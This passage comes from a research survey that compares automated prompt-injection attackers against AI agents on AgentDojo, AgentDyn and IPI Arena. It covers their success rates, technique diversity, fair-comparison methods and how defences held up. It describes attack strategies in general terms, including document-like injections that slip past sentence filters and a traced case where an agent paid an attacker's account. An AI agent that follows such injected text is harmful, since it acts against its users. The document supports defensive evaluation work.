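Yin and colleagues therefore trained the attacker on a series of increasingly hard models, moving to the next one only when the attacker already succeeded against it occasionally. Training on GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra produced an attacker that succeeded against Terra within ten attempts on 45.0% of cases from AgentDyn, a newer benchmark for agents. Leaving out Luna cut that figure to 1.6%. Starting with the weaker GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano cut the success rate on Luna from 87.5% to 1.4%, so an easy first model isn't enough.

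The attacker also worked on six models it had not trained against, with success rates within ten attempts ranging from 21.8% on Gemini 3.6 Flash to 95.4% on DeepSeek V4 Flash. It had trained only on AgentDyn's GitHub tasks, but it broke 29.9% of AgentDojo's pairs on Terra, where AgentDojo's usual template broke none.

The training gives one point for a success and none for a failure. While successes are scarce, it also adds a bonus for varied wording, but it never rewards a new technique. If Damianakis and Psounis are right, this attacker should succeed often but in only a few ways.

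### Success and coverage on AgentDojo

An attempt by PIMiner, the attacker that Wang, Yin and colleagues equipped with a library of strategy notes, takes about 24 times as much computing as one by AutoPI, so comparing attackers by number of attempts would be unfair. Damianakis and Psounis instead gave each attacker the computing time that AutoPI's full sweep of the benchmark had used, about 51 hours on one graphics processor, and counted any training before the attack toward that budget. The ASR column shows the share of pairs that each attacker broke within it.

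| Attacker | ASR at equal compute | Most attempts per pair | Techniques, of 34 | Sub-techniques, of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's strongest template | 10.4% | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| AutoPI, sweep without rewriting | 24.4% | 133 | 26 | 54 |
| AutoPI, sweep and rewriting | 42.9% | 529 | 31 | 78 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 32 | 22 | 48 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the strongest template | 68.2% | 601 | 20 | 35 |
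| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 41 | 21 | 38 |

The two coverage columns come from longer runs, in which PIMiner and Climbing the Hill had up to 100 attempts per pair. Both had more computing power than in the ASR comparison but still covered fewer techniques than AutoPI.

The result for Climbing the Hill depends on how its training is counted. Damianakis and Psounis estimated that training took 78 processor-hours and divided that time over the roughly 99,000 attempts they made with the attacker on two benchmarks. If they had counted all of it against AgentDojo, the attacker would have used up its budget before its first attempt. If they had counted none of it, the attacker could have made all 100 attempts and reached 87.4%. Dividing the training time is reasonable only for a tester who reuses the attacker on many targets. PIMiner had a different advantage, because Damianakis and Psounis built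 its library on AgentDojo cases against the same Qwen model.

The sweep covers the most techniques but breaks fewer pairs than the other adaptive attackers in the table. This tradeoff is clearest between AutoPI's two strategies, because the rest of the program is the same. When AutoPI rewrote the strong template, 99% of its successes kept at least one of the template's techniques, and all 20 techniques it found appeared within the first 100 attempts. The sweep had found 24 by then and eventually found 31. Running both strategies breaks 70.6% of pairs and covers 32 techniques, so a tester with time for two runs can use both.

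However, the count is a poor measure of the narrowness that Damianakis and Psounis complain about. Climbing the Hill covers 21 techniques, about as many as PIMiner, yet more than 99% of its successes include a claim of authority, so many of the other techniques must appear in only a few successes. A better measure of repetition is the average Jaccard distance between two successes, which is one minus the fraction of their combined techniques that they share. Two payloads that use techniques {a, b, c} and {b, c, d} share two of four, so their distance is 0.5. The average is 0.33 for Climbing the Hill, 0.60 for PIMiner and 0.75 for AutoPI's sweep, so by this measure the success-driven attacker does repeat itself much more.

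Breadth appears to help more when no strong template exists. Damianakis and Psounis also ran AutoPI on IPI Arena, the 41 scenarios released from the public contest, where AgentDojo's template broke none. The sweep broke 14 scenarios, PIMiner 16 and Climbing the Hill 15. Rewriting the failed template with the same number of attempts broke 12. On the 21 scenarios that were not used to build PIMiner's library, the sweep broke 10, PIMiner 9 and Climbing the Hill 8. These gaps are one or two scenarios, so they show only that the untrained sweep kept pace with two attackers that had prepared in advance.

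### The same trade with another unit

He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, found a similar conflict between success and variety. Their program reads the agent's list of tools and maps the routes by which an outsider's text could lead to a harmful action. It then runs two search procedures. "Explore" looks for consequences that no test has yet produced, while "exploit" repairs near misses and tries known weaknesses in new places. Each test specifies a consequence, an injection method and a place for the text. For example, a fake action item in a calendar entry might cause an unwanted email. Each combination of the three that has worked at least once counts as a unique vulnerability.

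Exploitation alone succeeded in 45.5% of tests and found 24 unique vulnerabilities. Exploration alone succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. With both, the program succeeded in 52.4% and found 96. The gap between 24 and 81 is large, but the design exaggerates it, because exploitation alone could test only the candidates from the first scan of the agent.

ASPIRE also shows that success rate and coverage can rank defences differently. PIGuard, the filter on incoming text, lowered the success rate on AgentDojo from 52.4% to 42.0% and removed 12 of the 96 vulnerabilities. MELON lowered the success rate only to 51.0% but removed 18 vulnerabilities.

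This doesn't show that techniques are the right thing to count. The 96 vulnerabilities include 43 different consequences but only six injection methods, so they differ mostly in what the agent did and where the injected text was placed. In the tests by He and colleagues, ASPIRE also wrote the user's request, while the searches it was compared with had to use the benchmark's fixed tasks, so their near-zero success rates are not comparable with ASPIRE's.

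### Generating from the list that scores it

AutoPI writes its payloads from the PIAtlas list and is then scored for coverage on the same list, which gives it an advantage. Damianakis and Psounis ran three checks to see how much this matters.

The first was blind labelling, in which three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 read each successful payload without seeing which attacker wrote it or which sub-technique the generator was aiming for. A technique counted if at least two of the three found it. Only 73% of the sweep's successes carried the intended sub-technique, so the labels don't simply repeat the generator's instructions. Blind labelling can't remove the bias in the list itself, though. A payload that used an unlisted technique would get no credit for novelty, and attackers that work without the list are more likely to write one. The labelling model's safety filter also left some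 payloads with too few labels, which excluded about 10% of PIMiner's broken pairs and 5% of Climbing the Hill's.

The second check compared equal numbers of successes, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a rare technique. With 98 successes each, AutoPI's sweep covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner was nine techniques in the full count but 2.5 in this check. The lead was wider on the pairs that the fixed template could not break, where AutoPI covered 26.0 techniques and PIMiner 20.8.

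The third check used embeddings instead of the list. Damianakis and Psounis replaced the attacker's goal in each payload with a placeholder and measured the distances between the texts. They also computed the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different texts a set contains. It is 1 if all the texts are identical and equals the size of the set if they have nothing in common. For 98 successes, AutoPI's sweep and PIMiner both scored 9.7, while Climbing the Hill scored 5.9. PIMiner led with a second embedding model, but AutoPI led with both models on the pairs that the fixed template could not break.

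The sweep shows more variety than PIMiner on the harder pairs, but over the whole benchmark PIMiner is close to it on two of the three checks. The sweep's advantage over Climbing the Hill is clearer.

### How each measure can mislead

Technique coverage gives the same credit to a technique that worked once and one that worked 400 times. ASPIRE's two diversity scores give more weight to how evenly a search spreads its successes. If pₖ is the share of successes in category k, and there are K categories, the scores are

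normalised entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln K

Gini–Simpson index = 1 − Σ pₖ².

The Gini–Simpson index is the chance that two successes drawn at random belong to different categories. Suppose ten successes fall into four categories as 7, 1, 1 and 1. The entropy is 0.68 and the index is 0.48, compared with 1 and 0.75 for an even spread. Entropy is misleading if K counts only the categories that the search reached, because a search that used two methods equally often would then score a perfect 1.

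Embedding distance is easy to inflate. Damianakis and Psounis cite work on RL-Hammer, another trained attacker, in which attackers raised their diversity scores by changing letter case and adding irrelevant openings. Damianakis and Psounis argue that such edits do not raise technique coverage, but this is doubtful because the obfuscation class includes text altered character by character and instructions buried in noise.

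Payloads that combine many techniques can also raise coverage. On IPI Arena, eight successful payloads from each attacker showed 16.9 techniques for PIMiner, 13.5 for Climbing the Hill and 8.8 for AutoPI's sweep, the reverse of the order on AgentDojo. A PIMiner payload carried 5.2 techniques on average and an AutoPI payload 1.6. Eight payloads with 1.6 techniques each can show at most 13 techniques, so AutoPI could not have matched PIMiner however varied its payloads were. Because the labels record which techniques are present and not which one persuaded the agent, a payload that claims authority, argues an obligation and imitates a notice counts for all three, even if two of them had no effect.

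Stopping at the first success biases the count in the other direction. If two techniques would both break a pair, AutoPI counts only the one it tries first. It starts with the techniques its developers thought most promising and leaves most of the obfuscation techniques until late. Of the 132 sub-techniques, 54 appear in none of its successes, and some of those may have come too late to be counted. A developer could mistake an uncounted technique for one that the target resists. Running the full sweep on every pair would solve the problem but require many more agent runs.

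### What a list of techniques leaves out

PIAtlas covers the wording of an attack, which is often not the important part. Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 publicly disclosed incidents and found that none needed more than three classes. In many of them, the important part was the delivery, such as hiding text in a part of a web page that people don't see. A corpus could cover all 34 techniques and still miss these attacks if it always put the payload in the same visible place.

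One of their own arguments for coverage has this problem. They report that Anthropic trained early versions of a model to recognise injections in tool results, and that these versions became more likely to follow instructions in text a user pasted. Narrow training left a gap here, but the gap was in where the text came from, so a broader list of techniques would not necessarily have revealed it.

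The list also matters less for defences that restrict what the agent may do. Damianakis and Psounis replayed AutoPI's successes against three such defences, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE. On the 351 pairs that all three supported, 2.6% to 8.3% of the payloads succeeded again, although the defences cut the agent's success on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. These are static tests, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

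The benefit for defenders is still mostly a prediction. Damianakis and Psounis recommend AutoPI's varied successes as training data, but they have not trained a model on them to test whether it resists more attacks than one trained on a narrower set. AutoPI broke only six of 97 pairs on Claude Haiku 5.5, so it supplies little training data for a strong target.

### One template stands in for people

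The only hand-written attack in AutoPI's comparison is AgentDojo's strongest template. It uses five techniques, but it is a single payload that Debenedetti and colleagues chose for its success rate, so that count is weak evidence of what a large human corpus would cover. Damianakis and Psounis had better material in PICorpus, which contains thousands of human-written attacks. Its benchmark templates together use all six classes, but they were not run against Qwen3.6-35B. Damianakis and Psounis also did not replay the 95 attack strings that IPI Arena released for 28 of its scenarios.

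AutoPI's breadth also depends on people. PIAtlas includes a sub-technique only if a public source has documented it, and much of that record comes from attacks that people invented. The generator receives a written definition of each sub-technique, so the sweep's 31 techniques mainly show how well a program can carry out published ideas and don't show that it can think of new ones.

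## Does search beat hand-written attacks when the comparison is fair?

Like AutoPI, AgentVigil builds on earlier human work. Its search starts from templates that people wrote. To measure what a search adds, a tester has to subtract what its starting material could do without it. AgentVigil is a good test case because Wang and colleagues claim that their fuzzer nearly doubles the success rate of hand-written attacks, and they also report how their starting templates did before the fuzzer rewrote any of them.

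Their results are for old models. The checkpoints they attacked range from a July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini to the open reasoning model QwQ-32B, from early 2025. The headline figure on AgentDojo comes from a December 2024 checkpoint of o3-mini that they describe as experimental.

On AgentDojo, the search produced its 30 new templates using 142 task pairs and an o3-mini agent, with another 173 pairs held back for testing. On VWA-adv, it produced its 100 templates in ten rounds, using 99 tasks and a GPT-4o agent, with another 100 tasks held back. The attacker in VWA-adv either misleads the agent about an object, for example about its colour, or diverts it to another action, such as putting an item in the shopping cart.

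### What the starting templates could do alone

| Target | Benchmark's own templates | Collected templates, before search | After search | Gain from better templates | Gain during search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini on AgentDojo | 38% | 63% | 71% | 25 points | 8 points |
| GPT-4o on VWA-adv | 36% | 54% | 70% | 18 points | 16 points |

On AgentDojo, three quarters of the improvement came from the collected templates, before the fuzzer had rewritten any of them. These templates are also hand-written, and without the fuzzer they would have beaten the benchmark's own templates by 25 points. On the web benchmark, the fuzzer's search accounts for nearly half of the improvement.

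The search had less room to improve on the better collection, so the share of the remaining pairs it broke is a fairer measure. A 63% success rate leaves about 53 of the 142 pairs unbroken, and the search broke about 11 of those, or one in five. On VWA-adv it broke about 16 of the remaining 45 tasks, or one in three. GPTFuzzer did far better on the questions where its starting templates had failed, but it had up to 500 queries for each.

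Repeating the old templates might have broken some of those 11 pairs without any rewriting. If each new template was tried on a quarter of the 142 pairs, the 30 rewrites took about 1,065 agent runs, or 7.5 extra tries per pair. A payload with a 3% chance of success on a stubborn pair would break it within 7.5 tries about 20% of the time, enough to account for the whole observed gain. The old templates could plausibly do that well, since CAISI's success rate rose substantially when its staff merely repeated their attacks. Wang and colleagues did not test repetition alone, so the eight-point gain includes whatever it would have added.

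The search may also have been too short. Thirty rewrites is very few for a fuzzer, and the larger gain on VWA-adv came with 100. But that test also used a different target and benchmark, so the two results don't show how the gain grows with the number of rewrites.

### What the ablation separates

Wang and colleagues ran an ablation on AgentDojo, testing two weakened versions of AgentVigil to see how much the missing parts matter. One started from the benchmark's own templates instead of the collected ones. The other kept the collected templates but picked seeds at random instead of using the scores and the selection rule.

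The version with the benchmark's templates stopped improving after about four rounds and ended well below the full system, so rewriting did not make up for a poor start, at least within ten rounds. AutoPI's weak-seed result was similar. Rewriting a template that failed everywhere broke slightly fewer scenarios than trying each technique on the list. A developer with limited time may gain more from collecting good templates than from refining the search.

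The version with random selection improved more slowly. This difference is the best evidence in the paper that feedback helps, because both versions rewrote templates and differed only in how they chose them. The result agrees with GPTFuzzer's comparison of selection rules, in which random choice did worst.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the corpus, the scoring and the selection are all critical. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because they removed the scoring and the selection together. A simple rule such as "rewrite the template with the highest success rate" might have done as well as the full method. Their chart of the results shows one curve per version, with no spread across repeated runs. Its scale is marked only up to 50%, so it can't be plotting the same quantity as the 63% and 71% in the text, and the curves can't be used to break down the eight-point difference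 any further.

### Five templates against an unknown number

For the comparison with hand-written attacks, Wang and colleagues used the five highest-scoring templates and counted a pair as broken if any of the five broke it (ASR@5). They do not say whether they pooled the hand-written baseline the same way. They refer to AgentDojo's "handcrafted adversarial prompts" in the main text, which suggests several, but to a "baseline handcrafted attack" in the appendix, which suggests one.

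Five templates can together succeed on 71% of pairs even if each succeeds on far fewer. The average success rate they need is about 14% if they succeed on entirely different pairs, 22% if their failures are independent (1 − 0.78⁵ ≈ 0.71), and 71% if they all succeed on the same pairs. A search's five best templates probably overlap a great deal, so the true average is likely to be towards the upper end of this range. But the published figure is compatible with five templates that are each weaker than a single baseline template at 38%.

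If the baseline did pool AgentDojo's four templates, the comparison is nearly fair, at five attempts against four. Pooling hand-written templates is easy enough. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which studies visual rendering as a defence against injections, runs seven templates on each of 130 AgentDojo pairs and counts a pair as broken if at least one succeeds. That takes 910 runs for each model and each way of presenting the text.

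AgentVigil's appendix adds templates from two other sources, InjecAgent and the Open Prompt Injection benchmark, and tests everything on two more models. Each table cell gives the success rate on the search pairs, then on the held-out pairs.

| Attack | o3-mini, January 2025 checkpoint | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| AgentVigil | 73% / 76% | 72% / 74% |
| AgentDojo's baseline | 47% / 49% | 45% / 47% |
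| Open Prompt Injection's baseline | 38% / 39% | 20% / 20% |
| InjecAgent's baseline | 15% / 11% | 14% / 12% |

On the later checkpoint, the generated set is 1.5 to 1.6 times as successful as AgentDojo's baseline, so "nearly double" holds only for the experimental checkpoint. The generated set scored about the same on both, 71% and 73%, while the baseline rose from 38% to 47%. The text beside the table gives different numbers for the later checkpoint, 72% and 74% for AgentVigil against 50% and 53% for the baseline, which would make the ratio about 1.4. The text's AgentVigil figures match the QwQ-32B column, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

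The table also lists separate scores for three hand-written sources. Together they would have broken at least 47% of the search pairs on o3-mini, and possibly far more if Open Prompt Injection's 38% were mostly pairs that AgentDojo's templates missed. A person with three published sources would try them all, so the pooled rate is the one a five-template search ought to beat.

### Are the held-out pairs really new?

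Wang and colleagues write that they randomly divided the adversarial tasks within each suite into a search set and a test set. If they shuffled pairs of user tasks and attacker goals, the same goal could appear in both sets with different user tasks. A template tuned to that goal would then have an advantage on supposedly unseen test pairs.

The set sizes suggest a stricter split. The original AgentDojo had 629 pairs, but the two sets contain only 315 in total (142 and 173). Halving each suite's user tasks and attacker goals separately, and rounding down for the search set, gives exactly these sizes.

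| Suite | All pairs | Search half | Held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 × 6 = 240 | 20 × 3 = 60 | 20 × 3 = 60 |
| Slack | 21 × 5 = 105 | 10 × 2 = 20 | 11 × 3 = 33 |
| Travel | 20 × 7 = 140 | 10 × 3 = 30 | 10 × 4 = 40 |
| Banking | 16 × 9 = 144 | 8 × 4 = 32 | 8 × 5 = 40 |
| Total | 629 | 142 | 173 |

Both totals would be unlikely to match by coincidence, so the two sets probably share no user task and no attacker goal. The missing 314 pairs would be those that combine a task from one half with a goal from the other. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but it makes the held-out results more credible than the description alone would.

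On the held-out pairs, the generated templates succeeded against o3-mini in 65% of cases and the hand-written ones in 34%. Both scores are slightly lower than on the search pairs, which suggests that the held-out half is a little harder and that the templates had not become tied to particular tasks. But both halves use the same suites, so the agent had the same tools and much the same data.

The web benchmark gives a less favourable result. Five selected templates scored 60% on the search tasks, where the whole search covered 70%, and 59% on the held-out tasks. The hand-written attacks scored 36% on the search tasks and 44% on the held-out tasks, so the templates' advantage shrank from 24 points to 15. With only about 100 tasks in each set, chance could account for some of that change. Still, 59% against 44% is the best estimate of what someone would gain by using these templates on new web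 tasks, and 59% is far less than double the hand-written rate.

Wang and colleagues break the results down by suite, and the generated templates helped most where the hand-written ones were weakest. On o3-mini's workspace pairs, for example, the generated templates succeeded in 63% of cases and the hand-written ones in 20%. On Slack, the rates were 81% and 64%. Weighted by the suite sizes in the table above, the suite results give 64% and 35% on the search pairs, instead of the headline 71% and 38%. The generated templates still do better, but a difference of a few points between two of the paper's numbers is no larger than the discrepancy between its tables.

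### Templates moved to other models

Testers often start with a hand-written corpus on a new model because it needs no preparation. Wang and colleagues tested whether a generated corpus can serve the same purpose by running their selected templates on models that were not used in the search. The AgentDojo templates come from the search against o3-mini, and the VWA-adv templates come from the search against GPT-4o. Each cell gives the hand-written success rate, then the generated one.

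| Target | AgentDojo, search pairs | AgentDojo, held-out pairs | VWA-adv, search tasks | VWA-adv, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 38% / 71% | 34% / 65% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 22% / 22% | 25% / 19% | 36% / 60% | 44% / 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% / 49% | 28% / 43% | 8% / 47% | 29% / 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% / 3% | 8% / 4% | 47% / 31% | 51% / 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | not tested | not tested | 49% / 67% | 50% / 67% |

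The generated templates did better than the hand-written ones on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, and worse on Claude in all four comparisons. On AgentDojo, they did no better on GPT-4o, although it has the same developer as o3-mini. The gap on GPT-4o's held-out pairs, 19% against 25%, is about ten pairs of 173 and could be chance. The Claude result is less likely to be chance because it recurs on two benchmarks and with two sets of generated templates.

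If the hand-written baseline is a single template, the generated set did worse on Claude than the figures suggest, because its five attempts per pair succeeded less often than one hand-written attempt. Pooling attempts inflates the generated set's success rate, so it can't explain why that set lost.

After reading the attacks, Wang and colleagues suspect that Claude is more vulnerable to simple prompts than to complex ones. That is plausible, and they could have tested it by shortening the generated templates and running them again. Selection is another possible explanation. The five finalists are the templates that did best against one OpenAI model, so they will tend to suit that model's peculiarities, whatever their complexity. Neither explanation means that a search would fail against Claude, because Wang and colleagues didn't run a search with Claude as the target.

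*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* tested transfer between models only for strings of gibberish. AgentVigil's templates are readable English, and they still lost most of their advantage on some models. A developer shouldn't expect a downloaded corpus that was generated against someone else's target to replace a hand-written one.

Wang and colleagues also tried the web templates on a local copy of a shopping site, built on software that real shops use. They posted one as a customer review, and an agent looking for reviews of a screen protector followed it to an address the attacker chose. The task took the agent more than ten steps, so the attack works outside the benchmark's own tasks. But they report no success rate and didn't try a hand-written attack on the same site, so we can't tell from this demonstration which kind of attack is better.

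### Defences, and what the published version added

The defence results come from the search sets, using the templates selected against an undefended agent.

| Target | Defence | Hand-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, AgentDojo | none | 38% | 71% |
| | a classifier that looks for injections | 13% | 25% |
| | repeating the user's request after each tool call | 21% | 12% |
| | special markers around tool output | 36% | 49% |
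| GPT-4o, VWA-adv | none | 36% | 60% |
| | markers and instructions that put the user first | 34% | 29% |
| | paraphrasing untrusted text | 27% | 33% |
| | markers and paraphrasing together | 30% | 27% |

The hand-written attacks beat the generated ones against three of the six defences. On the web benchmark, the gaps under a defence are three to six points on 99 tasks, so the two sets did about equally well. Wang and colleagues accept this for the web agent and attribute it to the complexity of their prompts. But for AgentDojo they write that AgentVigil "consistently outperforms the baseline", which is inconsistent with their own figures for the repeated request.

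The preprint and the version published in November 2025 have the same tables, and the published version repeats the claim of consistency. It adds a short limitations section, in which Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the search is expensive and that the attacks do relatively poorly against models such as Claude. It also adds an experiment that partly answers the awkward result. Wang and colleagues reran the search against an o3-mini agent that already had the repeated-request defence. The new search reached 74%, compared with 12% for the templates from the earlier search and 21% for the hand-written set.

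This is the paper's strongest result for search, because the method stayed the same and only the target it learned from changed. It fits VeriGrey's finding that the same defence had little effect on payloads written for the task. But the 62-point rise may not all come from rewriting. The starting collection may have contained templates that already worked well against the repeated request but missed the first selection because others did better against the undefended agent. Rescoring the collection on the defended agent would have found those. Wang and colleagues give no starting score for this run, so the rise can't be divided between selection and rewriting as it could for the undefended agent.

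The 74% and 21% figures also compare an adaptive attack with a static test. People can revise attacks too, as CAISI's red-teamers did. The new experiment therefore shows that any corpus has to be rebuilt when the defence changes, but not that a program rebuilds it better than a person would.

### What a fair comparison needs

Search and hand-written attacks need the same budget, and the right unit depends on the question. If the question is what a real attacker could achieve, the number of attempts matters most, because every failed attempt risks detection, as Damianakis and Psounis point out. If a developer is testing its own agent, only the amount of computation matters, which is why they compared attackers at equal computing time. In either case, the budget should include the runs used to choose the finalists. AgentVigil's five templates are the best of dozens of candidates, so a hand-written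 set should also be able to drop its weak members, using the search pairs, before the test.

Scoring a single attempt per pair avoids the pooling problem. On Qwen3.6-35B, PIMiner's first payload succeeded on 31.9% of AgentDojo's pairs and Climbing the Hill's on 42.6%, while the benchmark's strongest template succeeded on 10.4%. This is better evidence that generated payloads can beat a hand-written one than anything in AgentVigil's tables, since no attack got extra tries. The comparison still isn't entirely fair to the template, because both attackers had prepared in advance and wrote a payload for each pair, whereas the template is the same text every time.

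Where attackers do get several attempts, both sides should pool the same number of payloads, and the hand-written payloads should come from the best collection available. AgentVigil's 63% shows how misleading a benchmark's default templates can be as a stand-in for human work. The comparison should also include two controls that cost little to set up:

- the starting collection, replayed until it has used as many runs as the search;
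- the same rewriting with seeds picked at random.

The search's gain over the replayed collection would measure how much generating new text helps, and its gain over random rewriting would measure how much feedback helps. Because search results depend partly on luck, each arm needs several runs from scratch.

The test pairs should share no user tasks or attacker goals with the search pairs, and preferably one whole suite should be kept out of the search. This test is harder than AgentVigil's, and the reusable payloads in the 80-pair study failed it on GPT-5.

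Search and hand-written attacks have to be judged by the same definition of success. *Render Before Reading* separates strict success, in which the agent completes the attacker's goal with the right details, from a relaxed count that includes failed attempts at the harmful action. A search that learns from near misses could look much better on the relaxed count. The tester should also report a ceiling, based on how often the agent achieves the attacker's goals when the user asks for them. Damianakis and Psounis ran that check 50 times on Qwen3.6-35B and counted the pairs in which it succeeded at least once. Most published evaluations don't report a ceiling, so readers assume that an attack could have reached 100%.

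Finally, the targets should be current, but there is little published evidence on current models. Damianakis and Psounis know of no public code for AgentVigil and left it out of their comparison, so there are AgentVigil results for models from 2024 and early 2025 but none for the models they tested. Hand-written templates have also become much less effective. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on a gateway that authorises an agent's tool calls, reports that AgentDojo's strongest template never succeeded on two 2026 models. The test used 20 banking pairs per model, and zero successes in 20 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

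When the baseline is close to zero, a ratio such as "nearly double" means very little. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the hand-written template broke four of 97 AgentDojo pairs and AutoPI's full sweep broke six. PIMiner and Climbing the Hill each broke five, with at least 50 and 100 attempts per pair respectively. AutoPI's result is 50% better than the template's, but the difference is only two pairs. If two attack sets were tested on separate samples, telling a 4% success rate from a 6% one with the usual statistical confidence would take roughly 1,900 pairs per set, and AgentDojo has 949. Running both sets several times on the same pairs would reduce that number, but a benchmark on which almost every attack fails is poorly suited to comparing them.

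## Do generated attacks reduce overfitting to a fixed set?

Researchers use "overfitting" for two problems with fixed sets of attacks. A defence can score well because it recognises the published attacks, then fail against new ones. A model trained on a fixed set can also learn to resist only the tricks in it. To expose the first problem, a tester needs attacks written for the finished defence. To avoid the second, a developer needs varied training data, and a program that generates thousands of payloads may not provide it, because they may all use the same few tricks.

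Two earlier results point to the first kind. CAISI's red-teamers and AgentVigil's repeated search both succeeded far more often with attacks developed against the finished target. Each result covers only one target, so they don't show how common the problem is.

### Rewriting an injection for each defence

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models. It keeps the simulated workplaces of AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but a language model rewrites the injection for the agent and defence being tested. It covers six suites: banking, Slack and travel from AgentDojo, and GitHub, shopping and daily life from AgentDyn. It leaves out AgentDojo's workspace suite because the agent completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of cases, which gives the search for better injections little feedback.

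The simulated attacker can write to a place that the agent will read. It doesn't know the user's request or which defence is running, and it learns only how often each injection succeeded. It does know, as anyone who reads the literature would, what general kinds of defence exist. The search handles one attacker goal and one such place at a time:

1. The program scores some starting injections by counting the user tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. They come from AgentDojo's strongest template, from the trained attacker RL-Hammer, and from TopicAttack, which writes an invented conversation that drifts from the user's subject to the attacker's goal.
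2. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the five best attempts with their scores and guesses what kind of defence is active.
3. It writes one new injection, usually by changing one element of a good attempt or combining two. Its instructions list five styles, from direct orders to text shaped like the surrounding document, and describe which defences each style tends to survive.
4. The program runs the agent on the user tasks that lead it to that place, and adds the result to the list.

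After six rounds, the search returns its best new injection. The three AgentDojo suites contain 389 task pairs, so six rounds take about 2,300 agent runs per combination of model and defence, plus the runs that score the starting injections. Each injection has to work for every user task that reads from the same place, whereas VeriGrey and AutoPI write a payload for each task pair.

### Which defences held

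The table gives results for the three AgentDojo suites. Each of the last two columns lists the ASR of AgentDojo's strongest template first, then AutoDojo's ASR.

| Defence | How it works | User tasks GPT-4o-mini completes without an attack | GPT-4o-mini, template / AutoDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash, template / AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67% | 58.6% / 52.4% | 50.4% / 34.7% |
| Reminder | warns the model before each tool output | 68% | 39.3% / 40.4% | 45.0% / 29.6% |
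| Spotlighting | marks tool output as untrusted | 60% | 51.7% / 46.8% | 54.5% / 36.2% |
| PromptGuard | deletes suspicious sentences | 63% | 54.2% / 49.4% | 41.9% / 30.1% |
| PIGuard | deletes suspicious sentences | 44% | 0.0% / 28.0% | 0.0% / 4.6% |
| ProtectAI | deletes suspicious sentences | 47% | 7.2% / 15.4% | 4.6% / 6.4% |
| DataFilter | a language model removes injected text | 65% | 12.6% / 33.4% | 14.4% / 26.5% |
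| Progent | limits tool calls by a policy drawn from the user's request | 63% | 8.2% / 7.7% | 1.5% / 3.6% |
| DRIFT | plans the tool calls and checks departures from the plan | 49% | 2.6% / 6.4% | 3.9% / 9.0% |
| CaMeL | plans from the request alone and checks where each argument came from | 26% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.3% / 0.3% |
| ROPE | blocks calls whose sensitive details come from untrusted text | 60% | 6.4% / 4.4% | 3.3% / 3.9% |

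PIGuard is the clearest case of a fixed set inflating a defense's score. On GPT-4o-mini it stopped AgentDojo's template on all 389 pairs, but 109 of AutoDojo's injections succeeded, 81 of them in the banking suite. In one of these runs, traced by Ma and colleagues, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the injected text reads like part of that bill, with the attacker's account as the payee. PIGuard didn't flag the text because no sentence in it looks like an order, and the agent paid. The experiment doesn't show that PIGuard's developers tuned it to AgentDojo's template, because the template is mostly orders and a filter that looks for orders would catch it anyway. But someone who saw only the template's 0% success rate would have concluded that PIGuard stops injections in general rather than one style of them.

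This weakness is worst when the user leaves decisions to the documents the agent reads. AutoDojo got past PIGuard in 17.3% of cases where the user's request specified the action and all its details. The rate was 31.1% when the agent had to read some of the details from a document, and 54.2% when the request left the action itself open, such as "do everything on my to-do list". The last figure is rough because it comes from only 24 pairs across four user tasks. The order makes sense, though, because an agent that has to take instructions from a document can't treat every instruction in it as an attack.

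Defences that restrict the agent's actions mostly withstood the attacks. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo did no better than the template against Progent, CaMeL and ROPE. DRIFT was the exception, and Ma and colleagues point out that it relies partly on a language model's judgement of whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, which rewording can influence. CaMeL withstood the attacks, but the agent completed only 26% of ordinary tasks with it. On AgentDyn, both tested models completed under 7% of tasks with Progent, while GPT-4o-mini completed 43% with ROPE, close to its 47% without a defence.

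There are three reasons to be cautious about these good results. Four of the six people who built AutoDojo also built ROPE. To save money, the searches against Progent and DRIFT used a cheaper helper model inside the defence than the final tests did, so the reported rates may be lower than a search against the real configuration would reach. AutoDojo also only rewrites text, so it is a weak test of a defence that ignores wording.

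Attack success depends as much on the model as on the defence. Without any defence, the template succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 on one of the 389 pairs, and AutoDojo succeeded on seven. On GPT-5.4-mini, AutoDojo raised the success rate against PIGuard only from 0% to 5.1%. The largest differences between static and adaptive scores are on GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the five models.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from ASPIRE's, reports a similar gap on Qwen3-4B. Averaged across defences, the success rate was 21.7% for the strongest static attack on each defence and 41.8% for the strongest adaptive one. This comparison is less reliable than AutoDojo's because the static attacks ran on 420 task pairs and the adaptive ones on 40 pairs chosen for being vulnerable, so some of the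 20-point rise must come from the easier pairs.

### How much the rewriting added

Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo reached 26.0% after two rounds of rewriting, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Most of the gain must therefore have come in the first two rounds. The instructions already name a style that looks like an ordinary document and explain which defences it suits, so a model might do nearly as well on its first try, without seeing any scores. When Ma and colleagues also gave the rewriting model PIGuard's internal scores and the reason for each failure, the rate fell to 23.4%, because the model concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote text that no longer persuaded the agent.

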